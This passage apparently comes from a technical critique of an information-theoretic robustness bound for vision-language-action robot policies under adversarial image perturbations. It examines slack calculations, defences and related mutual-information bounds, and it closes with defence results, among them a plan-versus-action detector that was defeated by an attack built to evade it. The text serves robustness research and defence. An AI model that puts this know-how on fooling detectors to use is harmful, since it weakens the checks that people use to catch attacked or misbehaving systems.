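| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 1.46 | 76.1 |

As the attack grew stronger, the robot went from completing most tasks to completing none, while its robustness score rose slightly and the slack in the bound shrank.

Across all four suites, Tai reports the opposite pattern, with a slack of 16 to 23 nats without an attack and 78 to 138 under PGD at 8/255. But the slacks without an attack exactly equal H(A*) minus capability and robustness, so the calculation left out the encoder term. That term should be largest without an attack, and under the Gaussian formula it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. The apparent separation between safe and attacked robots comes from omitting it.

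A comparison of defences gave no sign of a trade-off. Adversarial training of a small set of extra weights lowered the robustness score at 8/255 from 1.37 to 0.16 nats, while the table lists capability as 7.54 nats before and after. JPEG compression of the image raised the encoder term by 41 to 101 nats and left robustness about the same. Tai suggests using such shifts to find out where a defence acts, since retraining the language model moved the encoder term by at most 8.7%. This use of the shifts may be helpful, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

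A further 144 settings covered OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and the smaller policy SmolVLA. The test in these settings was whether robustness is at most the entropy of the clean action, an inequality that is true by definition.

Tai acknowledges several limits. The pixel budget is too high by thousands of nats, the estimators are biased, and the main theorem was tested on a real model only with OpenVLA and LIBERO. The theorem gives no method for building a better policy, and it doesn't cover poisoned training data or hidden backdoors. Tai also warns against ranking defences by slack alone.

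### What a useful bound would need

A useful bound would have to connect lost information to failures. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, did this for classifiers. Let m be the least information, in nats, that an attacker can leave between the input and the features a classifier uses. With K equally common classes, the error under attack is at least

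1 − (m + ln 2) / ln K

For ten classes and m = 1 nat, every classifier built on those features misclassifies at least 26% of inputs. The bound falls to zero once m reaches 1.6 nats. A similar bound for 256⁷ equally likely actions is above zero only when m is below about 38 nats, and all of Tai's encoder estimates are higher than that.

The bound should also use the most damaging attack. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) studies attackers who, during training, give a learning agent a false picture of how its environment works. If the attacker always replaces one environment with the same false one, an agent that knows the rule can reverse it. The paper's attacker therefore chooses the false environment at random, in a way that minimises the mutual information between the true and false environments within a limit on average cost.

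In the paper's example, one side thinks the other is equally likely to have strong air defences or not, and sends drones to find out. The other side tosses a coin to decide whether to switch its defences on, so the probes reveal nothing and any guess is wrong half the time. If using the wrong plan always reduces reward by at least c, the average loss is at least c/2 however the first side responds. The proof requires each possible environment to have a different best plan.

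For a robot, the relevant information is about the correct action, not about every pixel. The data processing inequality gives

I(A*; Ã) ≤ I(A*; X̃)

for every policy that meets the conditions above, and the attacker can choose the permitted change that makes the right-hand side smallest. This works for any generator. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020) calculates the corresponding minimum for labels in small examples. In one of them, a single combination of label and input has a probability of 94%, and an average distortion of about 0.05 is enough to remove all information about the label. *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (2020) treats the same problem as a game between a classifier and a constrained change to its input.

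Even this bound would probably allow much better policies than today's. An image with pixel changes too small to notice, or with a patch that covers nothing important, still shows where the cup is and where it should go. The 100% failure rates therefore seem to come from how current policies use the image, not from missing information.

Recent results on defence fit this explanation. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), seven patch attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%. A defence that detects the attack and intervenes raised the rate to between 42% and 75%, while preserving performance on unattacked images. Such gains may not last once attackers know about the defence. Trinh and colleagues tested a different detector, which compares a robot's written plan with its actions. It was nearly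 perfect against a simple attack but no better than chance against one designed to evade it.
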